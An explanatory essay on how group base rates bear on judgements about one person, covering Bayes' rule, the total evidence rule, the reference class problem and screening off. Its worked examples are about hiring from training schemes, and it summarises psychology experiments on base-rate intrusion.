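# Group probabilities and judgements about one person

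## What a group rate says about one member

A group rate, or base rate, is the share of a group that has some trait, such as the share of a clinic's patients who have diabetes or the share of a course's graduates who can do a certain job. Doctors, insurers and employers use group rates to judge individual people, partly because the rate is often available before anyone has met the person. If the assessor knows nothing else about a member, the group rate is the probability that the member has the trait. After an interview, a test or a month of shared work, the assessor knows more, and the probability can be far from the group rate. Statisticians, philosophers, psychologists and lawyers sometimes disagree about how far the probability should move and when to leave the group rate out of the judgement altogether.

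An employer might ask how probable it is that a graduate of a training scheme is capable, meaning able to do a stated job to a stated standard. A similar but separate question is how probable it is that a particular graduate is capable, given what the employer has just seen her do. Statisticians write these probabilities as P(capable | group) and P(capable | group, direct observation). The bar means "given", and direct observation means evidence about the particular person, such as an interview, a work sample or a performance record. An employer who has watched a candidate work for a week and still quotes the scheme's rate has answered only the question about the scheme.

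### Conditional probability

The conditional probability P(H | E) is the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E. For anything one can count, it is the share of cases where H holds out of the cases where E holds, rather than out of all cases. In symbols, P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) uses the example of J. Doe, a randomly chosen American alive on 1 January 2000. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive that day died during the year, so Doe's probability of dying was 0.87%. If the assessor also knows that Doe was at least 75, the probability is 8.2%, because 1.36 million of the roughly 16.6 million Americans in that age group died. The probability differs only because the assessor knows more about Doe.

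Swapping the terms of a conditional probability usually changes its value. Of the people who died that year, 57% were 75 or older, but a person of that age had only an 8.2% chance of dying. Similarly, the share of capable people who pass a test differs from the share of passers who are capable, and the two are easy to confuse.

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap thought that people who argue over questions like which of the two figures is Doe's real probability are usually confusing two concepts. *Statistical and Inductive Probability* (Carnap, 1955) distinguishes them. Statistical probability is the frequency of something within a reference class, the group whose statistics one uses to judge a case. Inductive probability is the probability of a hypothesis given a body of evidence, so it can differ between two people looking at the same object. In Carnap's example, one observer knows only that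 a die is a regular cube, and another knows that it is loaded but not towards which face. Both should give the ace a probability of 1/6, while an observer who knows that the load favours the ace should give it a higher one. A group rate is a statistical probability, but an employer judging one candidate needs an inductive probability, which changes with what the employer knows.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

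The arithmetic of the change is simplest in odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 30% probability is odds of 30 to 70, or 3:7, and a horse at 7-to-5 to win has a 7/12 chance. Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, then reads:

later odds = earlier odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the person is capable than if not. For a pass on a test, it is the pass rate among capable people divided by the pass rate among the rest. A ratio of 1 means the observation has no bearing on whether the person is capable, and a ratio below 1 makes it less likely that they are. The rule follows from dividing P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) by P(not H | E) = P(not H) × P(E | not H) / P(E). P(E) cancels, so the overall pass rate isn't needed.

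Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, gives the example of a medical test. One patient is sick for every four who are healthy, so the odds that a patient is sick are 1:4 before the test. The test is positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. A positive result therefore raises the odds to 3:4, a probability of 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

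The same calculation works for group membership, which arithmetically is one more observation about a person. The odds that a random American would die in 2000 were about 1:114. Being 75 or older was about ten times as common among those who died as among those who survived. Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives roughly 1:11, the same 8.2% as before.

### Two training schemes

In an invented example, 30% of the graduates of training scheme A are capable, compared with 60% of the graduates of scheme B. An employer sets a work test that capable people pass 90% of the time and others pass 10% of the time, whichever scheme they attended. The likelihood ratio of a pass is 90/10, or 9.

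A candidate from scheme A starts with odds of 3:7 of being capable. A pass multiplies those odds by 9, giving 27:7, or a probability of 79%. A candidate from scheme B starts at 3:2 and goes to 27:2, or 93%. Counting people gives the same result for scheme A. Of 1,000 graduates, 270 of the 300 who are capable pass, as do 70 of the 700 who are not, so 270 of the 340 who pass are capable, which is 79%.

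A second pass multiplies the odds that the person is capable by 9 again if the two results are independent within each group, meaning that passing once makes a second pass no more likely among capable people or among the others. A pass on a much weaker test, which capable people pass 60% of the time and others 40%, multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

| What the employer has seen | Likelihood ratio | Scheme A | Scheme B | Gap |
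|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 30% | 60% | 30 points |
| One pass on the strong test | 9 | 79% | 93% | 14 points |
| Two independent passes on the strong test | 81 | 97% | 99% | 2 points |
| One pass on the weak test | 1.5 | 39% | 69% | 30 points |

Where a candidate trained hardly matters for most purposes after two passes on the strong test. After one pass on the weak test it matters as much as before, because both candidates' probabilities have risen by about nine points and the gap between them is the same. Observing someone reduces the influence of the group rate only as far as the observation is informative, and having met a candidate does not establish how informative the meeting was. An employer would need six independent passes on the weak test to have stronger evidence than one pass on the strong test.

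A failure on the strong test has a ratio of 10/90, or 1/9, so it exactly cancels a pass. If each candidate passes once and fails once, their probabilities return to the group rates of 30% and 60%.

Before any test, the odds that a scheme B graduate is capable are 3.5 times those for a scheme A graduate. Each test result multiplies both odds by the same number, so the ratio stays at 3.5. The gap in percentage points in the table closes because both probabilities approach 100%. After two passes, the chance that the candidate is *not* capable is 2.8% for scheme A and 0.8% for scheme B. That difference would not matter for a shop assistant, but it might for an anaesthetist.

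The result depends heavily on the assumptions that a pass is equally informative for every scheme's graduates and that the two tests err independently. If scheme A drills its students for this particular test, more of its weaker graduates will pass, and a pass from scheme A deserves a lower ratio than 9. If the second test repeats the quirks of the first, so that whoever got lucky once gets lucky again, the second pass multiplies the odds by less than 9, and in the extreme case leaves them unchanged. Real tests also give scores on a scale, which need a slightly different calculation, but the same principle applies.

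### The rule of total evidence

The employer now has two correct probabilities for the scheme A candidate, 30% given the scheme and 79% given the scheme and the pass. Nearly everyone would act on the 79%. Carnap made this a rule in his 1950 book *Logical Foundations of Probability*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, a person's fair betting rate at a given time is the probability conditional on all the relevant evidence they have then. Carnap thought ordinary speech already worked this way. A juror who calls the defendant "very probably innocent" means very probably innocent given everything that came out at the trial and the juror's general knowledge of people.

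This rule still needs a justification, as the British philosopher A. J. Ayer argued in 1957. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) retells his example of a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many more. Ayer asked why, if each probability is correct relative to its evidence, we should bet on the one based on more evidence. The Polish logician Janina Hosiasson had asked a similar question in 1931 about a card lying face down. If the card was drawn from a full pack, the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. Then someone notices a mark on the back, and only 1/5 of the marked cards are court cards.

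In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer with a proof that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Someone who sees the result first can choose the best act for each possible result. They can also choose the same act whatever the result, which is all that someone without the evidence can do. So the informed chooser does at least as well on average, and strictly better when some result would change which act is best.

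The two schemes illustrate the proof. Suppose that hiring a capable person gains the employer 1, hiring anyone else loses 1, and hiring nobody is worth 0. The employer should then hire anyone whose probability of being capable is above 50%. With no test, the best policy is to hire nobody from scheme A and everybody from scheme B, which makes a profit per 1,000 graduates of 0 from A and 200 from B. With the strong test, the employer hires only those who pass. Scheme A then yields 270 good hires and 70 bad ones, a profit of 200, and scheme B yields 540 and 40, a profit of 500. The weak test adds no profit because no result gives the employer reason to change the original policy. Scheme A graduates who pass are still less than 50% likely to be capable, and scheme B graduates who fail are exactly 50% likely, so hiring the latter neither gains nor loses.

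The same sums can be used to work out how much the employer loses by ignoring the group information. Suppose the employer gives the weak test to 1,000 graduates of each scheme but ignores where they trained. Passers in the mixed pool are 55% likely to be capable, so the employer hires them all and makes 100, instead of the 200 it would have made by taking the schemes into account. With the strong test, the employer loses nothing by ignoring the schemes, since a passer from either scheme is worth hiring and a failure from either is not. It would lose out again if there were one vacancy and two passers, one from each scheme.

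In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (2021), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz called the theorem's conclusion "clearly false". Schurz (2025), in *The requirement of total evidence*, sorts the counterexamples into two kinds. In one, getting the evidence costs something. In the other, the choice itself is correlated with the facts that decide how it turns out, as in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in which someone has already predicted what the chooser will do. Hiring is not like Newcomb's problem, because a candidate is capable or not whatever the employer decides. But cost does matter in hiring, since a day of trial work for each of 300 applicants may easily cost as much as it earns.

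Good's proof is about gathering new evidence, while Carnap's rule is about evidence one already has. Good replied that existing knowledge is like a record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation, usually one that takes little effort. By the same argument as for running the test, an employer who already has a candidate's references should read them.

Reading everything matters because one fact can change how strongly another counts as evidence. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006), a man's statement that his name is Fritz is good reason to believe it until one learns that he is a pathological liar. Similarly, a pass on a work test is weaker evidence if the answers leaked the night before, because the likelihood ratio of 9 was for a test that nobody had seen beforehand.

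The rule asks for all the relevant evidence, so a fact that leaves the probability unchanged can be left out, as Schurz notes. A candidate's group would be such a fact if recruiters knew everything that directly makes a person good at the job, but they rarely do. When their information about those qualities is incomplete, Schurz concludes, the rule directs them to use the group information too. This raises the expected quality of the person they hire, but it also guarantees that some better candidates lose out to worse ones, which Schurz counts as a loss of fairness. Theorems about expected value can't settle whether an employer may use such information at all. For accuracy, though, the best estimate for the scheme A candidate with one pass is 79%. The scheme alone gives 30%, and the pass alone does not yield a probability.

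It is less clear how literally to take the demand for *all* the evidence. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, was suspicious of it. People forecast the weather and catch balls without listing their evidence, and deductive logic works without any such rule. Suppes adds that what we know of an acquaintance "may be beyond imagining" and might be impossible to set out in full. That seems right about procedure, since an employer who has worked beside someone for a year cannot write down everything that went into the judgement. It does not follow that the employer may leave out a fact that is readily available.

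In Suppes's example, a man called Jones is between 50 and 60, which gives one probability that he will live another fifteen years, and also between 55 and 65, which gives a lower one. The conflict disappears when the assessor uses both facts, which put Jones between 55 and 60. The probability to use is then the one for people of that age, if data on them exist.

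## Choosing which group to start from

There may be data on age alone, but an assessor who knows that Jones is between 55 and 60 usually also knows where he lives, what work he does and whether he smokes. No life table covers the men who match him in every respect. To get a rate, the assessor has to ignore some of these facts, and the rate depends on which ones. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

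### One man, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the problem in 1866. Suppose that eight out of ten men aged fifty live at least another eleven years. If we start from that figure, we can easily say something about a fifty-year-old man called John Smith. Venn instead started with Smith and asked which figure to use for him. Smith is fifty, but he is also English, has tuberculosis, and has an occupation and a home town. Each fact puts him in a different class with its own death rate, and nothing about Smith himself shows which class is the right one.

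Venn invented figures for another version of Smith, who is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. In these figures, 98 in 100 men aged thirty live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three rates can be true at once, since each describes a different group, and they conflict only when someone wants a single probability that Smith will live another year.

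Venn thought the conflict between two classes mild when one lies inside the other. He supposed that ninety-nine in a hundred animals die within a year, but nobody would insure a man called Smith at that rate, because other men resemble him far more closely than animals in general do. Men of his own age and trade resemble him more closely still.

The choice is harder when two classes overlap but neither contains the other. Suppose nine out of ten Englishmen come to harm from living in Madeira, while nine out of ten consumptives benefit from it. These rates don't settle whether a consumptive Englishman should go, because they are compatible with nearly all consumptive Englishmen dying there or nearly all recovering. Venn admitted that anyone forced to choose would rely on the man's consumption rather than his nationality. But that choice requires knowledge of disease, which the two rates don't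 provide.

### Reichenbach's rule and Hájek's objections

In 1949 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed what became the standard answer, which is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Philosophers call the step from a group's rate to one member's probability direct inference. Paul Thorn's *Two Problems of Direct Inference* gives the example of a neighbour's dachshund called Flint. Someone who knows what share of dogs have fleas and what share of dachshunds do should use the dachshund figure to estimate the probability that Flint has them.

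There is a good argument for starting from the more specific group when the assessor knows all the relevant rates exactly. Thorn's *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* compares policies that give the same probability to everyone about whom the assessor knows the same things. Of these policies, preferring the more specific group gives the most accurate probabilities. This holds under every "proper" scoring rule, meaning every way of scoring forecasts under which forecasters do best by stating what they believe.

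The two training schemes show how starting from a narrower group can reduce forecast error. In a pool with equal numbers of graduates from each scheme, 45% are capable. The error of each forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for a capable person and 0 for anyone else. Forecasting 45% for everyone gives an average squared error of 0.2475. Forecasting 30% for scheme A's graduates and 60% for scheme B's reduces it to 0.225.

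Exact rates are rare, however. The philosopher Alan Hájek also raised several objections to Reichenbach's rule in 2007. "Reliable" is vague, since there is no sample size at which statistics suddenly become reliable. Two classes, such as Englishmen and consumptives, can overlap without either being narrower, and there may be no data on the people who belong to both. Williamson (2022) likewise argues in *Direct Inference and Probabilistic Accounts of Induction* that the rule, which Schurz favours, faces "formidable" problems.

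Hájek thinks Smith has no single true probability of dying, because a probability always relates an outcome to a condition. Smith has one probability of dying given that he is English, another given that he is consumptive, and so on. Asking for his probability with no condition attached is like asking how far away Madeira is without saying from where. This removes the philosophical puzzle, but Hájek concedes that an insurer still has the practical problem of deciding which condition to use when setting Smith's premium.

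Treating the probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not help either. Hájek argued that such theories either run into the same problem or leave it unclear why anyone should act on probabilities. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine: a doctor who calls the figure for a patient a degree of belief still has to decide which considerations should determine it. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, think that statistical tools ease the difficulty when someone makes many predictions at once, but not when they judge a single individual.

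### How narrow is too narrow

Suppose an employer has records on 10,000 people who hold a national qualification, of whom 4,000 turned out to be capable. Ten of the 10,000 went to the same college as the current candidate, and six of those ten were capable. The college group is narrower, but it is not obvious that the employer should start from 60%.

The 95% interval for the national rate runs from 39% to 41%, and the interval for the college runs from about 26% to 88%. If the college's true rate were 26%, a group of ten would contain six or more capable people only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 88%, a group of ten would contain six or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The data are consistent with any rate between those two, including the national 40%. If the college's true rate were 40%, six or more of its ten graduates would be capable about one time in six.

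The college's observed rate can differ from its true rate by chance, because it is based on only ten people. The national rate is off by however much the college's true rate differs from the country's. With ten people and a rate near 40% or 60%, the typical error from chance (the standard error) is about 15 percentage points, so the college figure is the better estimate only if the employer expects the college to differ from the country by more than that.

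| People in the narrow class | Typical error from luck | 
|---|---|
| 10 | 15 points |
| 25 | 10 points |
| 100 | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 1.5 points |

Probably few colleges differ from the national rate by 15 points, but many could differ by 5, so a hundred former students would be a reasonable basis for preferring the college's own figure. Venn's advice was much the same. He would widen the class by dropping one attribute at a time until the gain in numbers no longer made up for the loss of resemblance.

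A class shrinks quickly as the assessor adds facts about the candidate. If each of ten yes-or-no facts halves the number of people remaining, the 10,000 records come down to about ten. The assessor can therefore reach a class too small to be useful after listing only ordinary facts such as sex, region and whether the candidate has a driving licence.

Six out of ten is weak evidence that the college is better than average. The employer can use a figure between 40% and 60%, which usually has a smaller error than either rate. Thorn proposes in *Direct Inference from Imprecise Frequencies* that even minimal information about the share in a narrower class is enough to rule out using the broad rate unchanged, unless someone has rigged the narrower class.

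### A class of one

Taken literally, the preference for narrow classes leads to a class containing only the candidate. The share of capable people in that class is either 0% or 100%, and the task is to find out which. Thorn points out that if this class always took priority, nobody could ever use a group rate.

The philosopher Henry Kyburg avoided the problem by stating what the assessor knows about each class as a range. A narrower class then overrides a broader one only when the broader class's range does not fit inside the narrower class's range. Suppose that 25% of Californians have a degree, and that between 10% and 40% of southern Californians do. Since 25% lies inside that range, Kyburg would use 25% for a southern Californian. A class of one person has a range from 0% to 100%, which contains every other range, so it never overrides a broader class.

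Thorn thinks Kyburg's test is too permissive. In his counterexample, 51% of the balls in all the urns made by a certain company are red, and an assessor wants the probability that a particular ball in one of those urns is red. The urn holds 100 balls, and the assessor then learns that 49 of them are white. At most 51 can be red, and there may be far fewer. Since 51% lies within the range from 0% to 51%, Kyburg's test leaves the probability at 51%, although that is now the highest possible share of red balls in the urn, not a fair estimate of it.

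Thorn's replacement compares the narrow class with an arbitrary subset of the same size. If the assessor knows more about the share of red balls in this urn than they would know about an arbitrary hundred balls from the company's stock, the overall rate no longer applies. Learning about the white balls gives the assessor such knowledge. Picking out one ball does not, so the overall rate still applies to a class containing only that ball.

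The same reasoning applies beyond urns. Using a group's rate for one person assumes that this person is as likely to have the trait as someone drawn at random from the group. The assumption fails when the assessor knows something relevant that sets the person apart from the other members.

The same reasoning explains why nobody may construct a class to get the answer they want, a problem Kyburg noticed in 1961. Suppose 70% of dachshunds live to twelve. Thorn forms a class out of Flint and all the dachshunds that will die before twelve. It is narrower than the class of dachshunds, and Flint belongs to it. With a hundred dachshunds, the share of this class that reaches twelve is 0 out of 30 if Flint dies before then and 1 out of 31 if he doesn't. Nobody should conclude from this that Flint will die young, because Thorn chose the other dogs for their early deaths but included Flint regardless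 of how long he will live.

Thorn's test can rule out a rate, but it does not supply a better one. The assessor who has counted the white balls knows that 51% is too high but still has to work out what figure to use.

### Two rates and no data on the overlap

Reichenbach recommended suspending judgement about cases like the consumptive Englishman until someone has collected figures on people who belong to both groups. Employers and doctors often can't wait that long, and some philosophers have looked for a way to calculate a probability from the two groups' rates alone.

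Thorn's *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* uses the example of Robert, who has a south-facing apartment on the third floor of his building. Among the building's residents, 60% of those with south-facing apartments own a car, as do 40% of those on the third floor. Nobody has counted the car owners among residents with south-facing apartments on the third floor. Kyburg and his co-author Choh Man Teng would say only that Robert's probability of owning a car lies between 40% and 60%. Thorn's method gives exactly 50%.

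He gets there by taking every pair made up of one south-facing resident and one third-floor resident, and keeping the pairs in which both own a car or neither does. Robert paired with himself is one of these. The share of the remaining pairs who own cars follows from the two rates:

(0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) = 0.5

This is the same as multiplying the odds, here 3:2 by 2:3. With rates of 60% and 70%, the odds are 3:2 and 7:3, which multiply to 7:2, or 78%. That is higher than either rate and outside the range that Kyburg and Teng would allow. Thorn defends this result by arguing that if each of two facts makes car ownership more likely than not, both together should make it more likely still.

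The philosopher John Pollock proposed a formula for the rate of a trait in the overlap of two classes that also uses the rate in the wider population. Thorn objects that it gives peculiar answers. If 1% of everything has some trait, and each of two classes has it at a rate of 50%, the formula puts the rate in their overlap at about 99%. But this is peculiar largely because Pollock took the wider population to be all objects. With a sensible population, the wider rate matters a good deal.

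Suppose 20% of all applicants for a job are capable, compared with 60% of those from scheme B and 40% of former apprentices. A candidate belongs to both groups. Thorn's formula gives her a 50% chance of being capable, so the apprenticeship would lower her chances compared with scheme B alone, even though former apprentices are twice as likely to be capable as the average applicant. Pollock's formula multiplies the odds for the two groups and divides the result by the odds for all applicants. This gives 1:1 divided by 1:4, which is 4:1, or 80%.

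Bayes' rule gives 80% if the two kinds of training are independent among capable applicants and also among the rest. They may not be. If the apprenticeship and the scheme teach the same things, the second adds little evidence, and the answer is closer to 60%. An employer who knows the rate for all applicants should still use it, since 50% is hard to defend when both facts count in the candidate's favour. But no formula can recover the true share of capable people among those who have done both. As Thorn accepts, rates of 60% and 40% are compatible with any share in that group, so a modest sample from it would be more useful than either calculation.

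### Passing a screen changes the class

A group's rate describes the people in that group, but an assessor often meets only those who have passed an earlier selection. In the running example, a scheme A graduate who has passed the strong work test belongs to a group with a rate of 79%, not 30%, because the test removed most of the others. The numbers below start from 1,000 graduates of each scheme, again with the second pass independent of the first.

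| Class | People left | Capable | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A, everyone | 1,000 | 300 | 30% |
| Scheme A, one pass | 340 | 270 | 79% |
| Scheme A, two passes | 250 | 243 | 97% |
| Scheme B, everyone | 1,000 | 600 | 60% |
| Scheme B, one pass | 580 | 540 | 93% |

Suppose a firm distrusts scheme A and makes its graduates pass a test twice, while scheme B's graduates need to pass only once. Among the people it hires, those from scheme A are then 97% likely to be capable and those from scheme B 93%. A manager who gives the harder projects to scheme B's graduates because B is the better scheme is favouring the group less likely to be capable. The firm's distrust of scheme A was accurate when it set the tests, but the extra test already accounts for it.

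A test weaker than this one could also reverse the order. After one pass each, scheme B's graduate has 3.5 times the odds of scheme A's, so an extra test for scheme A's graduate reverses the order if passing it multiplies the odds by more than 3.5. The weak test would leave scheme A's graduates at 85%, still behind scheme B's.

The 79% for a graduate who has passed already takes the pass into account. An employer who multiplies the odds by 9 for the same pass counts it twice and gets 97%. The opposite mistake is to conclude that nearly all of scheme A's applicants will be good because nearly all the scheme A staff already on the payroll are. The applicants haven't taken the tests yet, so their rate is still 30%.

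People also choose which group to join, and their choices can change the group's rate. Venn noticed that an insurer could charge consumptive Englishmen bound for Madeira either the English premium or the consumptive one and still balance its books, provided that people went on applying in the same proportions as before. But the consumptive Englishmen would soon find out that the consumptive premium was lower and apply as consumptives. The English table would lose its best risks, and the people left on it would fare worse than the table predicted. A training scheme's rate could change in a similar way if the scheme became known for producing good staff and different people started applying.

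### Choosing a class in practice

For an assessor with several group rates to choose from, a few questions do most of the work:

- What did people have to do to get into the figures, and has this person done the same? A rate among staff, survivors or people who finished a course does not apply to those who have only just started.
- Does anything relevant set this person apart from the other members? If so, the rate needs adjusting for it, or a different class.
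- How many people does the rate describe, and is there a reason to expect a narrower class to differ from a broader one by more than luck would produce? A plausible cause, such as a change of syllabus, is a better reason than a difference in the numbers alone.
- Did the people in the figures have to meet the same standard? A scheme's success rate at routine work may be a poor guide to its success rate at difficult work.
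- Would the assessor use the same class for the next candidate?

The last question is the best protection against a class chosen to suit a conclusion. If an employer judges one applicant by her college and a similar applicant by his region, and the switch helps the applicant the employer already preferred, the group rate has little influence on the decision. Strange boundaries are another warning. "Graduates aged 27 to 31 from the northern colleges" may be a sensible class, but someone should be able to explain why it stops at 31.

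Padding a group with dissimilar members is harder to spot. Thorn discusses an example of Pollock's in which at least 90% of birds can fly and there are at least ten times as many birds as sea tortoises, so at least nine-elevenths of the creatures that are birds *or* sea tortoises can fly. Herman is in this combined group, but he is a sea tortoise, and the high rate comes entirely from the birds. The same thing happens when a small training centre quotes the results of the large, successful chain that has just bought it.

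Even an honest search can mislead if it covers many classes. Suppose that 40% of people are capable in every one of twenty separate classes, and that the records hold ten people from each. The chance that at least one class will show seven or more capable people out of ten is about two in three. Someone who searches all twenty and reports only that class will quote a real figure that is high mostly by luck. It helps to choose the class before looking at its rate, and to report the rates of neighbouring classes beside it. If these run from 30% to 70% and there is no good reason to prefer one, the candidate's starting probability is uncertain by about that much. The employer will then learn more from watching the candidate work for an hour than from searching the records again.

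## When direct observation makes the group irrelevant

Watching someone work can do more than move a probability away from the group rate. For some questions it makes the rate irrelevant, and the best estimate is then the same whichever group the person belongs to. Philosophers and statisticians call this screening off. If G is the person's group, T is a fact about the person and Y is the outcome in question, then T screens off G from Y when

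P(Y | T, G) = P(Y | T)

In words, once the assessor knows T, learning G does not change the probability of Y.

In the example of the two training schemes, capable people pass the strong test 90% of the time whichever scheme they attended, so someone who knows that a candidate is capable does not need to know where she trained to predict her result. Being capable screens off the scheme from the test result. But a pass does not screen off the scheme from being capable, because a candidate who passes is 79% likely to be capable if she attended scheme A and 93% likely if she attended scheme B. Whether the scheme is relevant therefore depends on which fact the assessor has observed and which outcome they want to predict.

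### The charity's guest list

Three psychologists at Harvard and MIT devised an example in 2017. A charity decides which medical professionals to invite to an event solely by whether each person is a doctor or a nurse. Doctors are likely to get an invitation and nurses are not. Men are more likely than women to be doctors, so if we don't know two people's professions, a man is more likely than a woman to be invited. But a female doctor is as likely to be invited as a male doctor.

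Suppose 70% of the men and 30% of the women are doctors, and the charity invites 90% of doctors and 10% of nurses.

| | Doctors | Doctors invited | Nurses | Nurses invited | All invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 men | 700 | 630 | 300 | 30 | 660 |
| 1,000 women | 300 | 270 | 700 | 70 | 340 |

Men have a 66% chance of an invitation and women 34%. Among doctors, both sexes have a 90% chance, and among nurses, both have a 10% chance. Someone who knows only a person's sex should use the group difference to estimate that person's chance, but once the person's profession is known, their sex doesn't change the estimate.

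Hans Reichenbach, who also proposed the rule of using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, coined the term "screening off" in *The Direction of Time*, which came out after his death. Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2021), in *Screening off generalized*, show that his mathematics gives the size of the gap between two groups when T screens off G:

P(Y | G) − P(Y | not G) = [P(T | G) − P(T | not G)] × [P(Y | T) − P(Y | not T)]

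For the charity this is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Neither factor can be more than 1, so the gap between the sexes cannot exceed the gap between the professions.

T can be a step between the group and the outcome, or a common cause of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* describes the second case. If scheme B admits only people who can already do the work, their skill on entry explains both why they are in the scheme and why they succeed afterwards. An employer who knows a candidate's skill on entry then learns nothing more from the scheme's name.

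Reichenbach's definition also requires the group to be uninformative when T is false. Atkinson and Peijnenburg use Queen Victoria's family to show how this requirement can fail. Her son Leopold had haemophilia, a hereditary disease in which blood does not clot properly. His daughter Alice carried the gene, and her son Rupert had the disease. Given that Alice was a carrier, Rupert's chance of having haemophilia was one half, whether or not Leopold had it. But suppose we know only that Alice was *not* a carrier. If Leopold had the disease, Alice and all her sons must have had it too. If Leopold was healthy, she had no copy of the gene to pass on. "Not a carrier" covers two opposite conditions, and we can tell which one applies from Leopold's health. Similarly, "unqualified" in hiring covers both people who failed the final exam by one mark and people who never enrolled.

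### Do people drop the group when they should?

The same three psychologists tested this on 5,138 people recruited online. In the first experiment, 399 participants read either about the charity or about a factory that makes spoons, two stories with the same logic. Metal spoons usually come out intact, plastic ones often break, and the factory decides which to keep solely by whether they are intact. Each participant then rated two cases that shared the fact that mattered and differed in one that did not, such as a male and a female doctor, so the two ratings should have been equal. The scale ran from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely), and participants could look back at the story while answering.

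| Known fact | Rating | Rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | man 6.18 | woman 4.36 | 1.8 |
| Nurse | man 3.70 | woman 5.58 | −1.9 |
| Intact spoon | metal 6.52 | plastic 5.10 | 1.4 |
| Broken spoon | metal 4.91 | plastic 3.73 | 1.2 |

The psychologists used the term base-rate intrusion for the error of using the group rate after direct observation has made it irrelevant. In the opposite error, base-rate neglect, people give too little weight to a rate that is still informative.

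The name fits the results for spoons better than the results for people. The factory keeps more metal spoons than plastic ones, and participants rated plastic lower whether the spoon was intact or broken, as they would if they were relying on the overall rate. The charity invites fewer women than men, so anyone relying on that rate would also have rated the female nurse lower. Instead, participants rated her nearly two points above the male nurse. They also rated her above the female doctor, which contradicts the charity's rule. They seem to have been judging how well a person's sex fitted the profession.

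To check whether participants had misunderstood, the psychologists repeated the experiment with a comprehension check and got the same result. If unusual combinations such as a male nurse had confused people, many ratings should have been at the bottom or the exact middle of the scale, but hardly any were. The pattern held in further experiments with stories about race, nationality and age.

The fourth experiment had 411 participants and combined three changes to the wording. Participants were no longer told that the charity would invite more men than women, or that men were likelier to be doctors. Each person was also identified individually, so that participants could see exactly what they knew and what they had to judge. The difference between male and female nurses shrank to 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. Male doctors still had a small advantage over female doctors, 5.76 to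 5.51. The material still affected the ratings of participants who read about the factory. Making only one or two of the changes reduced the error in judgements about people but did not remove it.

How far these results apply to ordinary judgement depends on how one reads the original wording. People usually assume that whoever tells them something thinks it relevant, so a participant who has just read that men are more likely to be doctors may feel invited to use that fact. The psychologists reply that people also hear constantly about group differences in daily life. That is a fair reply, but it means the results mostly show what people do when someone has just reminded them of the group rate.

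The error also occurs outside judgements about people. Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, notes that more than a dozen studies have found failures to screen off, many of them with neutral material such as interest rates and trade deficits. Rehder proposes that people imagine only a few possible states of affairs, starting with those that fit all the causal links, so a cause and its distant effect seem linked even when the step between them is known. If that is right, the error should disappear when no state fits all the links, and it did when Rehder described one of four links as preventing its effect. Time pressure seems to make little difference, since participants in a 2024 experiment, *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure*, failed to screen off to much the same extent whatever the deadline.

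Ferreira, Soro and colleagues (2022), in *When Type 2 Processing Misfires*, made group proportions irrelevant in a different way. In one of their problems, a study has 996 women and 4 men, but the researchers interviewed equal numbers of each in the first week, and Jo was one of those interviewed. Jo is finishing an engineering degree and likes loud music and beer. Because Jo comes from an evenly split sample, the make-up of the whole study no longer matters. Participants still followed the irrelevant proportions in 26% of such problems, and in 51% when the problems came in a rapid series. They followed the proportions more often when these were relevant (46% and 74%), so they were sensitive to the difference. In the rapid series, people who followed relevant proportions also tended to follow irrelevant ones, except for those with a perfect score on a short test of reflective thinking.

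Other studies suggest that people give more weight to facts about the individual than to the group. Rubinstein and Jussim (2025), in *How and When Do Individuating Information and Social Category Information Influence Implicit Judgments*, cite a large meta-analysis of people's stated judgements about others. Highly relevant information about the individual had an average effect of r = 0.71, while group membership had an average effect of 0.25 even when it was all that people knew. Results from reaction-time measures are more mixed. Cao and Banaji, in *The base rate principle and the fairness principle in social judgment*, told some participants that Elizabeth was a doctor and Jonathan a nurse. These participants reported the jobs correctly, but on average were still faster to pair Jonathan with "doctor". Rubinstein and Jussim found later studies in which such facts reversed the reaction-time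 pattern, and others in which they only weakened the original association. They also warn that reaction-time measures may be noisier, which would make any effect look smaller.

### Where screening off fails

Some reluctance to drop the group is reasonable, because few outcomes depend on a single checkable fact as the charity's invitations do. Often the assessor has seen only a sign of the fact. Suppose nobody knows a guest's profession, but the guest is wearing a white coat, as 80% of the doctors and 20% of the nurses do. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a man in a white coat is 90% likely to be a doctor and a woman in one is 63% likely. Their chances of an invitation are 82% and 61%. The coat reduces the gap from 32 points to 22 but doesn't close it, because some people in white coats are nurses.

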